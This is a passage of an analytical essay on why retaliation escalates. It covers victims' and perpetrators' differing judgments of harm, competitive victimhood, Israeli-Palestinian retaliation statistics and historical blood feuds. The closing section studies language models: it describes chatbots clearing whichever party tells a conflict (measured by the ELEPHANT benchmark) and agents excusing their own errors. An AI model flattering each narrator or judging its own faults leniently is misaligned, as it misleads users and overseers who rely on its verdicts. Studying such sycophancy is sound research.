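One way to limit the losses is to forgive only as many defections as accidents can explain. *Longterm TFT*, a rule in *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), counts how often the other player has answered cooperation with defection. If one move in ten goes wrong, 100 acts of cooperation should draw about ten accidental defections, and the rule keeps cooperating until the count reaches 16. Using the rule requires the error rate, which people in a quarrel rarely know. A rule like this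 would also do badly with a partner who has a steady bias, because his errors all go in the same direction and would soon look deliberate.

### Costs, fear, exhaustion and leaving

Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The multiplier model has the same limitation. The people in it want only to get even, but the Dutch avengers in Elshout and colleagues' survey rated their revenge less than half as severe as the offence. If they had held back that much at the time, their conflicts could have shrunk even if they overestimated the harm done to them.

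The model also leaves out the effort and risk of hitting back. In real conflicts, a larger blow usually takes more effort and carries a greater risk of injury, arrest or losing a job. Fear may make a person give in after a very hard blow, which would bring the multiplier down to zero just when the model predicts the largest retaliation so far. It may also make him strike much harder than he was struck, to make sure that the other side can't reply.

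A constant multiplier leaves out exhaustion, which Richardson's equations include as fatigue. Fighters tire and governments run out of money, so a multiplier of 1.38 measured over eight light presses is weak evidence of how hard the fiftieth blow in a fight will be.

Finally, people can often leave, though Tom and Ned can't while they're in the back of a moving car. Someone who walks away has a multiplier of zero, which makes the product of the two multipliers zero, so one person can end an exchange by leaving, however biased the other is.

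## How groups in conflict compete over who has suffered more

Communities can rarely end a conflict by walking away, as individuals often can. Protestants and Catholics in Northern Ireland fought for about thirty years and then had to go on living side by side. When people there are confronted with a killing by their own community, they may respond by bringing up a killing that their community suffered. They call this "what-aboutry".

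Noor, Brown and Prentice (2008), in *Precursors and Mediators of Intergroup Reconciliation in Northern Ireland*, discuss competitive victimhood, a group's effort to claim that it has suffered more than its opponent. The group usually also claims that it deserved its suffering less. Even if it loses the argument about numbers, it can therefore still argue that its suffering was more unjust.

Groups compare more than deaths and injuries. *When Suffering Begets Suffering*, a review by Noor, Shnabel and colleagues (2012), also lists poverty and discrimination, threats to a language or religion, and lasting distress. In Chile, Augusto Pinochet's military regime directed most of its violence at the political Left. People on the Right, who had backed the regime, still point to attacks by leftist guerrillas and to what they lost under the previous government's reforms.

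The review lists the magnitude gap between individuals as one cause of competitive victimhood, but a group could come to believe it has suffered more without misjudging any single harm. Unlike the magnitude gap, which concerns one incident, competitive victimhood concerns a running total. If each side's newspapers cover mainly its own dead, readers on both sides can accurately judge every death they hear about and still arrive at different totals.

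### What the claim is worth

Groups compete to be seen as victims even though victims often seem weak. Noor and colleagues argue that the role has advantages, since a shared injury holds a group together and can support a demand for compensation. But groups don't always seek this role. In the first decades after the Second World War, many Israelis kept the Holocaust out of their national identity because it clashed with their image of the new Israeli as free and daring.

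A group's sense of having suffered can also excuse violence. Before the massacres in Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia, leaders reminded their followers of old injuries, some from as far back as the Ottoman Empire, and presented attacking as a way to prevent new ones. In experiments by Wohl and Branscombe, which the review cites, people felt less collective guilt about harm their group was currently doing if they had just been reminded of harm it had suffered. The two harms did not have to involve the same enemy, so a group can hurt people who never harmed it and still feel that it is owed something.

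Suffering may reduce blame because people tend to see each person involved in a wrong as either the one who did it or the one who suffered it. Gray and Wegner found that people held a car thief less responsible when they read that he was unusually sensitive to pain. If onlookers judge groups in the same way, a group that looks hurt will also look less guilty.

Outside support can decide a war, so groups have good reason to care what onlookers think. To win them over, a group has to look innocent as well as injured. Donors give less to victims of civil wars than to victims of natural disasters, apparently because they suspect war victims of having brought their suffering on themselves.

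Sometimes the word "victim" is enough to shift people's sympathy. *Victim framing shapes attitudes across diverse contexts* (Flusberg, Donnelly and colleagues, 2026) describes five experiments in which 2,941 Americans read invented news reports about a serious accusation or a police shooting. Some reports called the accuser or the person shot a victim, others called the accused or the police officer a victim, and the rest called no one a victim. Readers then rated, among other things, how much empathy they felt for the people involved and how responsible they thought those people were.

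The victim label shifted support in cases including a woman accused of sexually assaulting a man, a man accused of hitting his girlfriend, and a police officer who had shot an unarmed civilian. It also did so when a man accused of sexual assault called himself the victim. However, the effect was reliable only among readers who quoted the victim language when asked what had influenced them. These readers were not a random group, and someone who already sided with the accused man might have quoted his friend's description of him as a victim because it supported that view.

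Calling someone a victim can also reduce support for them. In an earlier experiment that Flusberg and colleagues describe, a report called Brett Kavanaugh, a US Supreme Court nominee accused of sexual assault, the victim of false allegations. Readers who didn't cite that language supported him less than readers whose report left it out. They were mostly more liberal than the readers who did cite it. All these stories were about individuals, but the same could happen to a group that appeals to outsiders who already favour its enemy.

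### Competing victims and forgiveness

In 2004, Noor, Brown and Prentice surveyed 181 Catholic and 137 Protestant students in Northern Ireland. The students rated how strongly they agreed with statements such as "more harm has been done to my community than to the other community". Those who agreed more strongly were less willing to forgive the other community and more likely to say that their own community's violence had been provoked or done in self-defence.

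The researchers explained these links by trust and loyalty. In their statistical model, competitive victimhood was associated with stronger attachment to one's own community and less trust in the other community, which predicted less forgiveness. The model accounted for 37% of the variation in forgiveness and 41% in how far students justified past violence.

A survey taken at one time can't show which attitude came first. When the researchers reversed the model, so that attachment and distrust led people to compete over victimhood, it fitted the data almost as well. The reversed model accounted for only 17% of the variation in forgiveness, but comparing it with the original on this measure is a little unfair, because it predicted forgiveness from one attitude and the original used three.

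The review reports a similar link between competitive victimhood and unforgiveness among Pinochet's supporters and opponents. In an experiment it describes, Chileans on the political Left read one of two invented quotations, supposedly from a recent survey. One presented the Right as the ultimate victims, and the other said both sides had suffered. Those who read that the Right had suffered most were less willing to forgive it, but only if they identified strongly with the Left.

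This is better evidence that arguments over victimhood affect forgiveness, but it is hard to tell which quotation caused the difference. Nobody read a neutral text, so acknowledging both sides' suffering may have made people more forgiving, or denying the Left's greater suffering may have made them less so. The Left suffered the greatest loss of life under Pinochet, so its supporters may simply have been annoyed to read something they knew to be false.

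Telling people that both sides have suffered may not stop them competing over who has suffered more, because it is difficult to get them to accept that the other side has suffered too. In a series of structured meetings between Jewish and Palestinian citizens of Israel, the participants often competed over victimhood.

Another approach is to give each side the acknowledgement it lacks. Nurit Shnabel and Arie Nadler, who co-wrote the review, propose that victims mainly want to regain power, while perpetrators want others to accept them as moral people. In experiments by Shnabel and others, Jews were more willing to reconcile with Germans after an empowering message from a German representative, and Germans were more willing to reconcile with Jews after an accepting message from a Jewish representative. The same pattern appeared when Jews and Arabs considered the killing of Arab civilians at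 Kafr Qasim in 1956.

The review cites separate studies of each side in the wider Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Israelis responded better to a Palestinian who expressed empathy for their suffering. Palestinians responded better to an Israeli who apologised and accepted responsibility, but only if they had some basic trust in Israelis. The need for trust limits the method, because people who compete over victimhood tend to have little trust in the other side.

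### When one side really has suffered more

When two groups are in conflict, one has usually suffered more deaths than the other, so a group's claim to have suffered more may be accurate. The students in Northern Ireland gave their opinions, which the researchers did not compare with a record of the harm each community had suffered. A student who said that her community had come off worse may therefore have been either biased or correct.

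The Second Intifada, a Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, had killed more than 3,200 Palestinians and about 1,000 Israelis by January 2005, according to Asali, Abu-Qarn and Beenstock in *The Cycle of Violence in the Second Intifada*. Palestinians who say their side lost more people in those years are correct. Israel's government has argued that it aims its attacks at military targets, while Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement, aims its attacks at civilians. Death counts can't settle that argument because it is about intent.

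A group's relative power may affect which of these arguments it prefers. Noor and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for researchers to test, that a weaker group will stress the size of its losses, which outsiders can count, while a stronger group will stress the injustice of its losses, which is harder to measure. If so, both sides could be right and still keep arguing, because one would be arguing about amount and the other about injustice.

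To show bias, researchers have to hold the harm constant. Hewstone and colleagues did this in Northern Ireland by having students read about a paramilitary attack and varying whether the attacker was Protestant or Catholic. Students who identified strongly with their own community favoured it when assigning blame. In experiments by Pratto and Glasford, Americans valued American lives above Iraqi and Afghan ones when the story involved national competition, even when the Americans were soldiers and the others were civilians. People who value lives this way could know the exact death toll on each side and still feel that their own side had lost more.

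### Our love and their hatred

A group that sees itself as the victim still needs to explain why the other side attacks it. In *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014) asked 497 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians whether Israelis who supported bombing Gaza did so out of love for Israel or hatred of Palestinians, and whether Palestinians who supported firing rockets into Israel did so out of love for Palestine or hatred of Israelis. Answers were averaged on a scale from 1 (certainly not) to 4 (certainly).

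| Motive | Israelis' rating | Palestinians' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Israelis' love of Israel | 3.10 | 2.77 |
| Israelis' hatred of Palestinians | 2.30 | 3.45 |
| Palestinians' love of Palestine | 2.23 | 3.34 |
| Palestinians' hatred of Israelis | 3.27 | 3.29 |

Israelis and Palestinians each thought their own people were motivated more by love than by hatred, and the other side more by hatred than by love, though Palestinians saw little difference between the two motives in themselves. The two groups agreed almost exactly about how much hatred motivated Palestinians, but Israelis failed to see, or refused to acknowledge, Palestinians' love. When judging Israelis, the two groups disagreed mostly about hatred.

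These figures don't measure anyone's real motives, since people may flatter their own side. Waytz and colleagues use "bias" to mean a tendency to answer in a certain way, whether or not the answer is wrong. They found the same tendency among 285 American Democrats and Republicans, with all differences fairly large (*d* of at least 0.73).

In another survey, of 498 Israelis, those who saw more hatred and less love behind Palestinian rockets were less willing to negotiate (*r* = −.23) and less likely to say they would vote for a peace deal (*r* = −.15). These correlations are weak, and the causation could go in either direction. A person who opposes negotiation for other reasons may find it convenient to believe that the enemy acts out of hatred.

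Waytz and colleagues then tested whether money could change people's answers. They asked 331 Americans, about four-fifths of them Democrats, to rate the opposing party's motives on a seven-point scale, and told all of them that the researchers would compare their answers with those of the other party. Half also heard that they could earn a $12 bonus for accuracy. People who weren't offered the bonus rated the other party's hatred at 5.27 and its love at 3.89. Those offered it rated hatred at 4.35 and love at 4.70, reversing the usual pattern.

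The effect of the $12 bonus may mean that people know more about their opponents than they usually admit. But participants won it by guessing how the other party would describe itself, so a cynical Democrat who assumed that Republicans would flatter themselves could have raised his estimate of their love without believing it. The bonus also made people slightly more optimistic about reaching agreement (*d* = 0.24), which suggests that some changed their minds, but it did not reliably make them more willing to negotiate. Nobody tested the bonus on Israelis or Palestinians, for whom the stakes are much higher.

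### Whether each side responds to the other

An Israeli who thinks that rockets come from hatred alone, or a Palestinian who thinks the same about air strikes, has no reason to expect fewer attacks if their own side holds back. Economists and psychologists have used dates and casualty counts to test whether each side's violence does depend on what the other has just done.

Jaeger and Paserman (2008), in *The Cycle of Violence?*, used the number of people killed each day between September 2000 and January 2005. They estimated one equation for each side. The equation for Israel's behaviour had this form:

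Palestinian deaths today = a constant + the effects of Israeli deaths on each of the past 14 days + the effects of Palestinian deaths on each of those days + other factors

Jaeger and Paserman accounted for the day of the week, political events, and the length of the barrier that Israel was building along the West Bank. They found that recent Israeli deaths still improved the prediction of Palestinian deaths, a relationship that economists call "Granger causality." Recent Palestinian deaths did not reliably predict Israeli ones, so the researchers concluded that only Israel retaliated in a predictable way.

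The contrast is less sharp than this suggests. They estimated that one Israeli death eventually led to 2.19 more Palestinian deaths (standard error 1.15) and that one Palestinian death led to 0.25 more Israeli deaths (standard error 0.15). Each estimate is a little less than twice its standard error, so the effects differed greatly in size but not much in certainty.

Haushofer, Biletzki and Kanwisher (2010), in *Both sides retaliate in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict*, confirmed that Israel killed more Palestinians after Palestinians killed Israelis. But they used a larger dataset and also counted all rockets fired, even those that killed no one. Rocket fire rose sharply after Israel killed Palestinians, and so did the chance that Palestinians would kill any Israelis, but the number of Israelis they killed did not.

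Much of the disagreement therefore comes from what the researchers counted. If a side often tries to retaliate but seldom kills anyone, its retaliation will look almost random in a record of deaths. Asali and colleagues point out that Palestinians could not move freely, that Israeli forces stopped many attacks, and that many attackers acted on their own. Jaeger and Paserman had themselves written in a VoxEU column that nonlethal violence still needed to be studied.

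Researchers also disagreed about the statistics. Golan and Rosenblatt (2011), in *Revisiting the statistical analysis of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict*, objected that the pattern of violence may have changed over the years, which can produce false links between two series. Haushofer, Biletzki and Kanwisher (2011), in *Reply to Golan et al*, answered that they had tested for this and allowed for differences between years. Golan and Rosenblatt also pointed out that the usual significance tests can mislead with data like these, where nobody died on most days and many people died on a few.

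Asali and colleagues reanalysed Jaeger and Paserman's data on deaths with models designed for such data and found retaliation on both sides. Even with the original kind of model, the evidence for Palestinian retaliation went from weak (*p* = .23) to borderline (*p* = .07) when they looked back 8 days instead of 14. A result that depends this much on the number of days chosen is a poor basis for saying that one side doesn't retaliate.

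Treating each side as a single person is also a simplification. In *Israel, the Palestinian Factions, and the Cycle of Violence*, Jaeger and Paserman found that Palestinian deaths rose after killings claimed by groups linked to Fatah, then the ruling Palestinian party, but found no such increase after killings claimed by Hamas and other factions.

The timing of attacks can't show who is to blame for a conflict either. Discover's *Israel and Palestine are Both Fighting Back...?* compares the Israeli-Palestinian conflict to the Second World War, in which the Allies spent the second half attacking but were still fighting a defensive war. A rise in attacks after a killing doesn't prove retaliation either. If an army kills militants because it expects an attack, and the attack goes ahead anyway, it will look like a response to the killing.

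Haushofer and colleagues conclude that Israeli military action leads to escalation, in the sense that it provokes more attacks instead of preventing them. Asali and colleagues' figures allow a rough check of a separate question, whether the attacks grow from one round to the next. They calculate a "kill-ratio", the number of people one side eventually kills for each death it suffers if the other side doesn't respond again. In the original model, the ratio was 1.32 for Israel and 0.094 for the Palestinians.

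These ratios work like the per-turn multipliers of two quarrelling people, so multiplying them gives the effect of one response from each side, about 0.12. One Israeli death would lead to 1.32 Palestinian deaths, which would lead to about 0.12 Israeli deaths, and the exchange would soon fade unless something else restarted it. On this estimate, both sides retaliated but their killings did not spiral, mainly because Palestinians could kill so few Israelis in return. The calculation leaves out rockets that missed, arrests and demolished houses. It also averages over more than four years, so it could miss a few weeks in which the killing grew.

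## Whether blood feuds grow, persist or balance out

A feud is a series of revenge attacks, usually killings, between families or similar groups that treat each attack as a debt. Feuds can last for decades and both sides count the dead, so they should be useful for studying retaliation spirals. But once an attack has killed somebody, the next can be larger only if it kills more people or somebody whose life people value more.

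A death toll alone can't show whether a feud is growing. Zbeedat (2026) reports in *This West Bank town reveals* that a feud between two families in the West Bank town of Beit Ummar began with an argument on social media and has killed seven people in four years. The feud escalated when the argument led to a killing, but the seven people could have died one at a time or in attacks that each killed more people than the last.

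### How feuding families keep score

William Ian Miller's *Bloodtaking and Peacemaking* (1990) is a study of feuding in medieval Iceland. First Things' *Art of the Feud* quotes his list of features that distinguish a feud from a war or a single revenge killing. The two groups take turns and keep score, and by custom each response should usually be roughly equal to the last. Fighters gather only occasionally, and a single encounter rarely leaves ten or more casualties. Revenge may be taken on someone other than the wrongdoer, and the avenger need not be the person who suffered most.

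This shared liability makes it harder to say what an equal response would be. If you kill my brother, I could get even by killing you, because you did it, or by killing your brother, because you would then lose a brother too. *Choosing the Avenger* (Miller, 1983) raises this question and finds a strange version of the matching rule in Icelandic compensation law, which required each of the killer's relatives, out to fourth cousins, to pay the corresponding relative of the dead man.

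Families also disagreed about what a life was worth. A Norwegian law that reached Iceland around 1270 condemned the "barbaric custom" of avenging a death on the best man in the killer's family, even if he knew nothing about the killing and the avengers could have reached the real killer. Suppose a poor man with a prominent cousin kills a chieftain. The chieftain's family may think the killer's life is worth less than the chieftain's, and kill the cousin instead. They consider the two sides even, because each has lost an important man. But the cousin's family has lost its leader over a killing he didn't commit, and may think the other side now owes it a life.

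The law is good evidence that people took this kind of revenge, but not of how often they did, because a government that wanted to suppress feuds had a reason to make them sound savage. Still, it shows that revenge could exceed the original harm even when nobody disputed the number of dead. The publisher of Miller's *Bloodtaking and Peacemaking* likewise says that people could not get even without "going one better".

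In many feuding societies, a family may avenge a death whether the killing was deliberate, accidental or in self-defence, according to *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* This rule gives the two families less reason to argue about intent, the judgment on which victims and perpetrators differ most reliably, but it also means that an accident can start a feud.

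Someone also has to agree to take revenge. Miller begins his article with Thorgerd, a woman in one of the sagas who uses part of a dead man's body to press someone to avenge him. Her effort suggests that avengers did not always come forward on their own. Relatives by marriage sometimes took on the duty, as did friends who had sworn to avenge each other.

Christopher Boehm studied a similar system in Montenegro for *Blood Revenge* (1984), drawing on archives and on fieldwork from 1964 to 1966. Otterbein describes a society of households, clans and tribes in which people traced descent through the male line. A 1955 newspaper report, *Blood Feuds in Montenegro*, describes a rule that avengers could kill members of the other family outside their home but not inside it. This slowed the killing, but the obligation to take revenge remained when somebody had to go out.

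### Peace in the feud, or a feud without end

The anthropologist Max Gluckman argued in *The Peace in the Feud* (1955) that feuds tend to limit themselves because the two sides are rarely strangers. People marry into other groups, foster other families' children and live among neighbours who aren't their kin. Anyone with close ties to both sides has a reason to want a settlement.

The best evidence for this view in Miller's material is that people acted on it. Families in the sagas and in *Beowulf* arranged marriages to make peace with their enemies, and one Old English word for a woman meant "peaceweaver". Beowulf doubted that this worked, saying that revenge usually follows soon after a prince is killed, however good the bride. In one saga, a man named Styr fights beside his cousins against his son-in-law and kills one of the son-in-law's men. Because his loyalties are divided, he then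 changes sides and evens the score by killing one of his cousins' followers.

Jacob Black-Michaud took the opposite view in *Cohesive Force* (1975), a study of feuds in the Mediterranean and the Middle East. He argued that feuds have no natural end, because the two sides never agree that they are even. When one family takes what it considers fair revenge, the other has a new death to avenge, and a payment may only postpone the next killing. The Norwegian law supports his argument, since a family that had lost its best man for a lesser man's crime was unlikely to accept that the feud was over.

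Both descriptions could be right about different places. In *Five feuds*, Otterbein (2000) analysed homicides in late nineteenth-century eastern Kentucky, where killers' families did not pay compensation. The feuding groups tried to eliminate each other through ambushes, attacks on houses and sometimes prearranged battles. Otterbein notes that where families do pay, anthropologists use theories of equilibrium to explain the apparent balance. But families may agree to payment because they already want peace, in which case payment would accompany balance even if it did little to produce it.

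### Sixty years in Clay County

One of the best-documented Kentucky feuds was in Clay County, where two rich salt-making families, the Whites and the Garrards, fought on and off for about sixty years. In *Violence and Local State Formation*, Blee and Billings (1996) reconstructed the feud from more than 1,000 court cases, along with tax rolls, deeds and newspapers.

The families began on the same side. Around 1840 they and their allies fought the county clerk, George Stivers, in a bloody battle over the courthouse. The cause of that quarrel is uncertain. Daniel Bates, a salt maker and Stivers's business partner, was accidentally wounded in the fighting. He blamed the Garrards, sued for $100,000 and forced them to pay the debts they owed him.

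Three years after the battle, Dr Abner Baker stood trial for killing Bates, and the Whites and Garrards took opposite sides. The governor sent the state militia to protect the court and stop an armed attack on the jail. In 1857, T. T. Garrard led the prosecution of John White for the murder of the county jailer. Three decades later, John G. White accused the Garrards of forcing Black voters to vote Democratic, and the quarrel ended in a fatal gun battle on election day.

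In the late 1890s, the violence spread across the county. Gunmen assassinated a sheriff, killed an imprisoned Garrard ally in a courtyard, and shot other prisoners through the jail windows. Neutral families began to carry guns. The governor sent the militia twice, but the killing continued. After the Whites and Garrards fought a gun battle at the courthouse, a newly arrived judge negotiated a truce, and the feud officially ended in 1901.

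The feud flared up every few decades, and the attacks grew sharply at the end rather than steadily, as they would in a spiral. Blee and Billings attribute the violence to rivalry among the elite, as the two families competed for control of local politics and profited from timber, coal and land. Farming had become so poor that many men needed work, and both families could recruit them as fighters.

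The quiet decades may also have been more violent than they appear, because the county's criminal court records from before 1893 have disappeared. The surge in violence therefore falls in the years with the fullest records. It was probably real, because other sources cover the earlier period and the state had rarely needed to send troops then, but its size is uncertain.

Misjudged harm may have played some part at the start, since Bates held the Garrards responsible for an accident. It is harder to see in the 1890s, because someone who shoots a prisoner through a jail window doesn't think he is returning a smaller injury.

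### Killings that nobody avenged

Corsica was famous for vendettas in the nineteenth century. Wilson (2019), in *Feuding, Patronage and the Courts in Nineteenth-Century Corsica*, reports at least 65 distinct feuds in that century. Between 1826 and 1831, crimes against the person were nine times as common in Corsica as in the rest of France.

Yet Corsican families rarely avenged a murder, Roger Gould estimated from court records in *Revenge as Sanction and Solidarity Display* (2000). Revenge typically followed when several people had joined the original attack, or when the attackers had hurt someone who had no part in the dispute. It seldom went beyond the nuclear family. When it did reach more distant relatives of the offender, equally distant relatives of the victim carried it out.

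Gould concludes that avengers followed a kind of tit-for-tat in which they tried to show as much solidarity as the offender's family had, rather than to inflict an equal injury. This would tend to keep a feud small, because a man who had acted alone gave the other side no reason to attack his cousins. In an earlier paper on the same society, *Collective Violence and Group Solidarity* (1999), Gould argues that researchers overestimate how often groups fight by assuming that hostility is enough to make members join in. Each member of a family may want revenge but prefer that someone else take the risk.

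Corsica could have had dozens of famous feuds even if revenge was rare. If one killing in five leads to a revenge killing, one in five of those leads to another, and so on, then out of 1,000 first killings, 800 go unanswered, 160 lead to one revenge killing, 32 lead to two, and eight lead to three or more. Those eight produce the trials, newspaper stories and legends, so someone who read only about them would conclude that Corsicans nearly always took revenge.

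The same problem affects most histories of feuding. Saga writers had little reason to tell of two families who settled a killing within a week, and newspapers sent reporters to Clay County because it was already notorious. Gould avoided much of this bias by starting from murders and looking at what followed. But court records can miss an ambush that nobody connected with an earlier death, and a family that saw the killer go to prison may have felt less need to retaliate.

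### Gang killings in Chicago

Street gangs allow a more exact count, because the police record nearly every killing. In *Murder by Structure*, Papachristos (2009) traced who killed whom in Chicago. In 1994, 284 of the city's 931 homicides involved a gang member as killer or victim, and 48 gangs took part. In 36 pairs of gangs, each side had killed someone from the other that year. There were only about 15 such pairs on average in 5,000 simulated networks where gangs were as active as in reality but had random opponents.

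He then coded 466 murders from 1996 and 1997 by whether the victim's gang killed a member of the killer's gang within the next six months. This happened in 45% of cases. The coding can't show motive, and two gangs at war might well have killed each other's members in that time anyway, so the share of murders deliberately avenged in this way was probably lower.

If each killing led to 0.45 more on average, the exchanges would die out. One murder would lead to 0.45 retaliatory killings, those would lead to about 0.2 more, and the whole chain would add about 0.8 deaths to the first. But the true average between gangs could be higher than 0.45. Papachristos recorded only whether a murder led to retaliation, not how many people the retaliation killed, and his 466 murders include victims who belonged to no gang, whose deaths seldom led to a killing in return.

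The hostilities lasted even though Chicago's homicide rate fell by a third between 1994 and 2002, from 33.4 to 22.3 per 100,000 people. The pattern of who killed whom in 1994 was correlated with the patterns in 1998 (0.53) and 2002 (0.44), although few members stay in a gang that long. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *The Diffusion of Lethal and Nonlethal Violence in Gang Networks* describes later research in which past conflicts also predicted gang violence in Boston.

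Gangs were more likely to retaliate for a killing if they had fought the same enemy before or if the two gangs' territories overlapped. A member of the Spanish Cobras told Papachristos that his gang had to retaliate because everyone was watching to see what it would do. A gang that thinks this way needs to respond in a way onlookers will notice, even if that means hitting back harder.

The largest escalation usually came before any of these exchanges began. Among the 1994 gang killings with a known motive, 98% grew out of arguments over something other than money, drugs or property, such as an insult or disrespectful graffiti. Shooting someone over an insult is an enormous escalation, whether the shooter misjudged the insult or wanted to make an example of the person who insulted him.

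### Guns and war among the Enga

The clearest evidence of growing harm comes from the Enga of highland Papua New Guinea, whose clans of 350 to 1,000 people fight wars to avenge injuries and insults. *Toward peace* (Wiessner and Pupu, 2012) covers 501 wars from 1991 to 2010, along with wars from before colonial rule. The 501 recent wars killed 4,816 people, about 1% of the population. The University of Utah's *How Tribal Courts Can End War* (2012) gives the average number of deaths in each period.

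| Period | Average deaths per war |
|---|---|
| Before colonial rule | 3.7 |
| 1991–95 | 19 |
| 1996–2000 | 17 |
| 2001–05 | 10 |
| 2006–10 | 5 |

The Enga fought with bows and arrows until 1990, and the anthropologist Polly Wiessner recalls taking her lunch up a hill to watch. Then young men began to use shotguns and semiautomatic rifles, some of which came from politicians, businessmen, the police and the army. Clans hired gunmen known as "Rambos", and ambushes replaced open battles. One elder told Wiessner that when he tried to settle a conflict as he had in the past, young men with rifles ordered him to leave.

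A change in how people judged harm is an unlikely explanation for a fivefold rise in deaths, because nothing suggests that the Enga suddenly began to exaggerate their injuries in 1990. Guns are a simpler explanation, since a man who repays a wound with a rifle is more likely to kill than a man with a bow, even if both want the same revenge. If so, the rise comes from delivery, the step at which Tom's shove sent his brother into the car window. However, the guns arrived together with the hired gunmen and the young men's defiance of their elders, so we can't tell from the figures how much each contributed.

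Deaths per war then fell by about three-quarters, even though the guns remained. Wars with one to five deaths rose from 23% of the total in 1991–95 to 74% in 2006–10. Wiessner attributes the change to exhaustion, Christian ideas of peace, and village courts that persuaded clans to pay compensation, usually in pigs. If she is right, wars fought with the same weapons can be long or short, depending on whether somebody can stop the fighting early.

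Part of the fall may come from how the researchers counted wars. They treated a peace agreement as the end of a war, so if clans made peace quickly and then fought again, the researchers would have counted two short wars instead of one long one. The number of wars did rise for most of the period. But it later dropped from a peak of 149 to 28 by 2010–11, according to Pacific Standard's *The Wars That Really Ended All Wars*, and total deaths fell too.

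The average from before colonial rule is less certain than the later ones. Bower reports in Science News that the researchers consulted historical accounts of 84 wars going back 350 years. People may have forgotten the smallest wars, which would make the average too high, or some of the dead, which would make it too low.

Peace has not held everywhere in Papua New Guinea. After fighting in February 2024, searchers recovered more than 60 bodies, according to PINA's *More than 60 bodies recovered from PNG* (2024). That is at least twelve times the average death toll of an entire Enga war in 2006–10. Dumavi (2026) reports in *Ipatas Backs Gun Amnesty in Enga Province* that in August 2026 Enga's governor was still urging people to give up illegal guns.

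Some recent violence began without an earlier killing to avenge. O'Regan (2026), in *Does extreme rainfall trigger tribal violence in PNG?*, describes a landslide in Enga in May 2024 that buried more than 2,000 people and forced survivors onto surrounding land. The fighting that followed was severe enough to hinder aid workers.

### Courts, allies and misjudged harm

None of these studies compared the toll of each attack with that of the one before, so they can't show what share of feuds grow. In Corsica, most killings led to no revenge, and in Chicago the same gangs kept killing each other without an overall rise in violence. Feuds clearly grew at times in Clay County and among the Enga, but both cases are well known partly because so many people died. Feuds therefore seem to end early most often, persist less often, and grow least often.

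Weak courts are a popular explanation for feuds. Karen Ericksen and Heather Horton compared 192 societies and found that blood revenge correlated strongly with the absence of an institutional system of justice, according to the blog Broadstreet. Families who can't call on a court have more reason to punish a killer themselves. This explains why only some societies have feuds, but a comparison between societies can't show whether the attacks within a feud get larger.

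Clay County had courts, and the feuding families used them often. Blee and Billings found 411 civil cases involving these families from 1807 to 1849, fewer than ten a year, and 361 from 1890 to 1901, about 30 a year. A larger population may account for some of the increase, but a lack of courts was plainly not why the families turned to guns. By the late 1890s, lawsuits and killings had become part of the same feud, and suspects were refusing to surrender because they feared the armed bands in court.

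People may also distrust the courts they have. *Blood Feuds in Serbia, Montenegro, and Albania Over the Past Two Centuries* describes how hostility to Ottoman, Yugoslav and Serbian rule in Kosovo strengthened Albanians' attachment to the Kanun, a customary code that permits revenge. Feuding survived there under all three governments. This supports Black-Michaud's claim that feuds persist, though a custom can last two centuries even if each quarrel ends quickly.

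Allies and new targets can enlarge a feud even if every attack kills just one person. *Blood Revenge in Civil War* points out that avengers who can't find or reach the killer may become willing to attack a wider range of people. Each new victim may have relatives who weren't involved before, so more families can have a death to avenge. A few violent men can also enlarge a feud. Among the Waorani of Ecuador, two men took part in or provoked the vast majority of raids until avengers killed them, according to *When cooperation begets cooperation*. The average person's bias matters less if so few people do most of the killing.

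Weapons are the best-supported cause of growth, since the Enga death toll rose sharply when guns arrived. The evidence for misjudged harm is much weaker, because nobody in these studies asked both families how serious they thought the same death was. A death is also harder to exaggerate than a shove. But people can exaggerate an insult or mistake an accident for an attack, so the magnitude gap probably matters most before anyone has died.

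## Whether language models judge harm by the role they are given

People can now tell a chatbot about their quarrels. The language models behind chatbots are trained on enormous amounts of human text, so they may have picked up some of the ways victims and perpetrators judge harm differently. Companies also run these models as agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision and often work with other agents. An agent can spoil another agent's work or have its own spoiled.

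A model's judgment could depend on role in three ways. First, it could side with whoever is asking. Suppose Anna left Ben's name off her slides, and Ben later told their manager that she misses deadlines. If both ask the same chatbot who was in the wrong, and it clears Anna when she asks and Ben when he asks, it is siding with the narrator. Second, suppose an AI agent made the slides. If it blames vague instructions for its own omission but would blame carelessness for another agent's, it judges itself more leniently. Third, suppose the missing name was an agent's. If a model rates the omission a 7 when told that it lost the credit, but a 2 when told that it made the slides, it rates harm to itself as larger than the same harm to another agent.

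Only this last effect is the magnitude gap itself. Siding with the narrator and excusing oneself both concern blame, and a model can shift blame from one party to another without changing its estimate of the damage.

### How a human gap could reach a model

Language models could learn to judge harm by role from their training text. People tend to write about conflicts from their own side, and in Messina and colleagues' study, people described about three times as many wrongs they had suffered as wrongs they had committed. If the training text has a similar imbalance, models learn from many more victims' accounts than perpetrators'.

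Another route is human feedback. After a model has learned to write, its developers usually train it on comparisons in which a rater, often a person, picks the better of two answers. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the model will learn to agree.

An assigned role could also be enough to produce the magnitude gap in a language model. Developers often tell a model to act in a role such as programmer or reviewer, and it may then write what people in that role typically write, even though it has nothing to lose.

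Raters who reward agreement would train a model to side with whoever is typing, but not particularly to exaggerate harm to itself. A model that does exaggerate such harm has more likely learned to imitate human victims.

### One conflict told from both sides

On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", people describe a conflict they were in, and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the forum to build a benchmark that measures how much models flatter their users. For one part, they took 1,591 posts in which readers had cleared the writer, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to retell each story from the other party's side. They then asked 11 models for a one-word verdict on each version. A model shows moral sycophancy when it clears both narrators.

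In one pair of accounts, a mother had told her daughter "you know nothing, you are young and stupid" during an argument about birth control, and the daughter later refused to help her. GPT-4o found whichever woman told the story not at fault. Google's Gemini cleared only the daughter.

Simpler tests can mistake moral disagreement for flattery, since a model that clears someone whom Reddit condemned may just have different morals from Reddit's. Giving the model each side's account of the same conflict avoids this problem. If it thinks the mother was right, it should condemn the daughter even when the daughter tells the story.

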